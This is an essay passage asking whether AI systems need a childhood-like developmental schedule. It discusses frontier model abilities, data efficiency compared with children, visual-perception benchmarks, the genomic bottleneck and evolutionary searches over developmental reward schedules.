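Developers train frontier language models on a schedule nothing like a child's, yet the models can already do much of what people would once have considered proof of general intelligence. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions a reported version of the more general hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and computer-checked progress on the equations that describe how fluids flow.

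The models can also work on one problem for a long time. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its successor could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the model after that managed at least 16 hours, or two working days. The length of the tasks that models could complete had recently been doubling about every four months.

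It has become hard to argue that a machine needs developmental timing to achieve breadth of ability. Mathematics and programming are among the hardest things people learn, though they are only part of the range of human abilities. These models do less well on the other three targets.

Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the 100 million that a person hears before mastering a language. The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because Llama 3 also learned programming and a vast number of facts that no child learns, and because a child also learns from sight, touch and conversation. The small models in the BabyLM competition learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But nobody has trained a model with anything like a frontier model's abilities on so little text.

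In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) criticize AI models most strongly for how little they learn during use. They write that models learn "essentially *nothing*" once developers release them. If the world changes, people have to collect new data and train the model again. They acknowledge newer methods that let models adjust while in use, but regard them as minor changes to a rigid system, whereas a child learns a whole language while already living in the world.

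This is too strong if learning includes keeping notes. In Liu and colleagues' search, each agent kept a private record of its earlier work. When the researchers erased these records between rounds, the agents could still read the shared results, but their best design scored 0.56 on the researchers' scale, compared with 1.04 when the agents kept their records. The researchers ran only one search of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, a model whose weights never change can benefit from weeks of its own experience. However, keeping notes does not let it practise a skill until it no longer needs the notes.

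### Human-like sight and human-like mistakes

The last target is human-like perception. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one AI model had answered wrongly. Some ask how many mugs in a picture have no steam, or what colour certain letters are in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%.

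Much of that fall comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model with a 1% chance of error on each answer would get all 16 right only 85% of the time, if its errors were independent. People would not be perfectly consistent either. In the final set, individuals answered 91% of the original questions correctly, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person, even though the researchers had chosen questions that people did well on and models had failed.

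About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. People did best on visual questions and worst on logic and arithmetic, while models did the reverse. Across 19 question types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the types people found easier tended to be harder for models.

More reasoning did little to improve models' performance on visual questions. When the researchers had one of Google's models reason less, its consistency score fell 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3 points on visual ones. This suggests that the problem arises when the model processes the picture, before it starts to reason.

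*GestaltBench* (2026) found a larger gap on pictures in which the viewer has to combine small cues into a whole. People averaged 66%, though only seven took part. Every model scored 8% or less on its median type of task, although the best model beat people on one of the 12 types. This weakness resembles that of the patients born with cataracts, who had trouble judging how the parts of a face fit together. But it may have a different cause, because the models differ from those patients in far more than their early experience.

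Results on other tests are mixed. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models have consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. But *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, and nine or more of eleven strong models failed on only two of them. The models mostly made errors on different questions, so existing designs could answer most of the 518.

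These models do not see quite as people do, and developmental training might help. The experiments that imitated infants' eyesight dealt mostly with shape, texture and depth, so they do not show whether the same training would fix errors in counting or following an arrow. Training on more pictures of partly hidden objects might work just as well, because objects that overlapped or hid one another often caused errors in Kelly and colleagues' test.

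### Learning from people who grew up

Someone who thinks developmental timing matters can object that language models benefit from human development indirectly, through their training text. The people who wrote that text spent years as children looking, handling and talking to discover which things are worth naming and which explanations make sense. They later wrote down the results, and a model gets those results without repeating the process.

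Given this objection, the models' success shows that a machine needs no childhood of its own if it can learn from people who had one, but not that search and raw data could have produced the same abilities without such people.

But children depend on other people too. Deaf children who gain access to a language late can have lasting difficulty with grammar, and no child works out arithmetic or history alone. If learning from others' knowledge disqualified a machine from having general intelligence, it would disqualify people as well. Unlike such a machine, though, a child also learns a great deal directly, before understanding any words.

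A stronger form of the objection holds that a model trained on human text can only rearrange what people already know. Dupoux and colleagues list this among the common worries about language models, which learn without interacting with the world. Machine proofs of open problems count against this objection, because no human text contained those proofs. But mathematics is a favourable case. A program can check each step of a proof, so testing an idea doesn't require a body, a laboratory or a person.

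The clearest way to answer the objection would be to train a machine without any human examples. DeepMind did this for Go in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without any stage like childhood. But the rules of Go also determine exactly who has won, which gave it a perfect measure of success, and nobody has built a machine with broad abilities this way. It is therefore unknown whether a machine trained without human text would need something like development to get started.

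### Searching for a developmental program

Engineers could search over the instructions for building and training a network, as evolution did for brains, and see whether the best instructions include a developmental schedule. They would not have to decide beforehand whether to copy the brain's schedule or do without one.

One reason to search in this way is that the genome is small. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so even one bit per synapse would take 16,000 times as many bits as the genome holds. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain rather than a list of connections. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful, because rules short enough to fit in a genome have to capture general patterns.

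In 2024 Zador and colleagues trained a small network, standing in for the genome, to generate the weights of a larger one. The small network took hundreds or thousands of times less information to describe than the larger one, yet the larger network could perform nearly as well before any training as an ordinary network did after training. On more complicated problems, the compression also helped the larger network learn new tasks. This supports Zador's view that a brain can start with a lot of useful structure. The result provides little evidence about developmental timing, because the small network produced all the weights at once rather than in stages.

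Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched directly for a schedule. A simulated agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Besides the reward for success, it received bonuses for making something happen, for visiting new places and for being near the goal. These stood for the motives of newborns, older infants and adolescents. The search could change the size of each bonus at five points during training:

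reward = task reward + 0.003 × (a × making something happen + b × novelty + c × nearness to the goal)

Here a, b and c are the numbers that change with time. Each search trained up to 12 agents from scratch in each of 15 generations and kept the schedules that led to the best performance on the task itself. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten new agents with each winning schedule. These were the average scores on this task and on a second one with three rooms:

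| Schedule | Key and door | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved schedule for that task | 0.744 | 0.902 |
| Task reward alone | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Human order of motives | 0 | 0 |
| Human order reversed | 0 | 0.628 |
| Equal bonuses throughout | 0 | 0 |

All the evolved schedules began by emphasising novelty, and none followed the human order. This is weaker evidence against copying human development than it appears, because equal bonuses, which have no order, failed just as badly as the human order. The bonuses in the hand-made schedules may have been too large, so that an agent could earn more by wandering than by reaching the goal. The evolutionary search could make them smaller. A fairer test would also tune the size of the bonuses for the human order.

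The advantage over the task reward alone is also uncertain. Scores varied a lot between agents, and the table shows only the best of four search methods for each task. In the three-room task, seven of ten agents scored zero with the schedules found by two of the methods. The best schedules for that task came from the first generation, which consisted of initial guesses, so evolution did not improve on them.

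Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose a much larger search of this kind. Their learner would have one system that learns by observing and another that learns by acting. A third would control the other two, deciding what data they learn from and when to switch between them. The search would work on two levels:

1. A set of numbers, playing the part of a genome, specifies the starting state of the two learning systems and the rules of the controller.
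2. The learner lives a simulated life. The two learning systems change with experience, while the controller's rules stay the same.
3. At the end, the program scores how well the learner did over its whole life.
4. The program changes the genome to improve the score and starts another life.

People would design only the simulated worlds and the score. The controller's rules could include a curriculum or a period of high plasticity, so the search could discover developmental timing. Dupoux and colleagues also suggest making the worlds more varied and unpredictable over generations, to help the three systems evolve together.

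The main difficulty is the amount of computation required. The outer search might need millions of results, and each one requires simulating a whole life. At 10^24 operations per life, a million lives would take 10^30 operations, so researchers would have to use much simpler learners or shorter lives. The simulated worlds would also have to be realistic enough to learn from and run much faster than real time. Dupoux and colleagues think machines that can learn broadly by themselves are probably decades away, and they do not insist that such machines copy living things in detail.

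A smaller version could still test whether timing helps. Researchers could run the search twice with the same budget, once allowing settings to change on a schedule during a learner's life and once keeping them fixed. If the first search kept finding better learners, timing would be useful for that kind of learner. Researchers would have to make sure the search tried schedules, because a program that keeps only immediate improvements can easily miss them. Safdar and Saadeldin told their agent that curricula were among the ideas worth exploring, but it never tried one in about 100 experiments.
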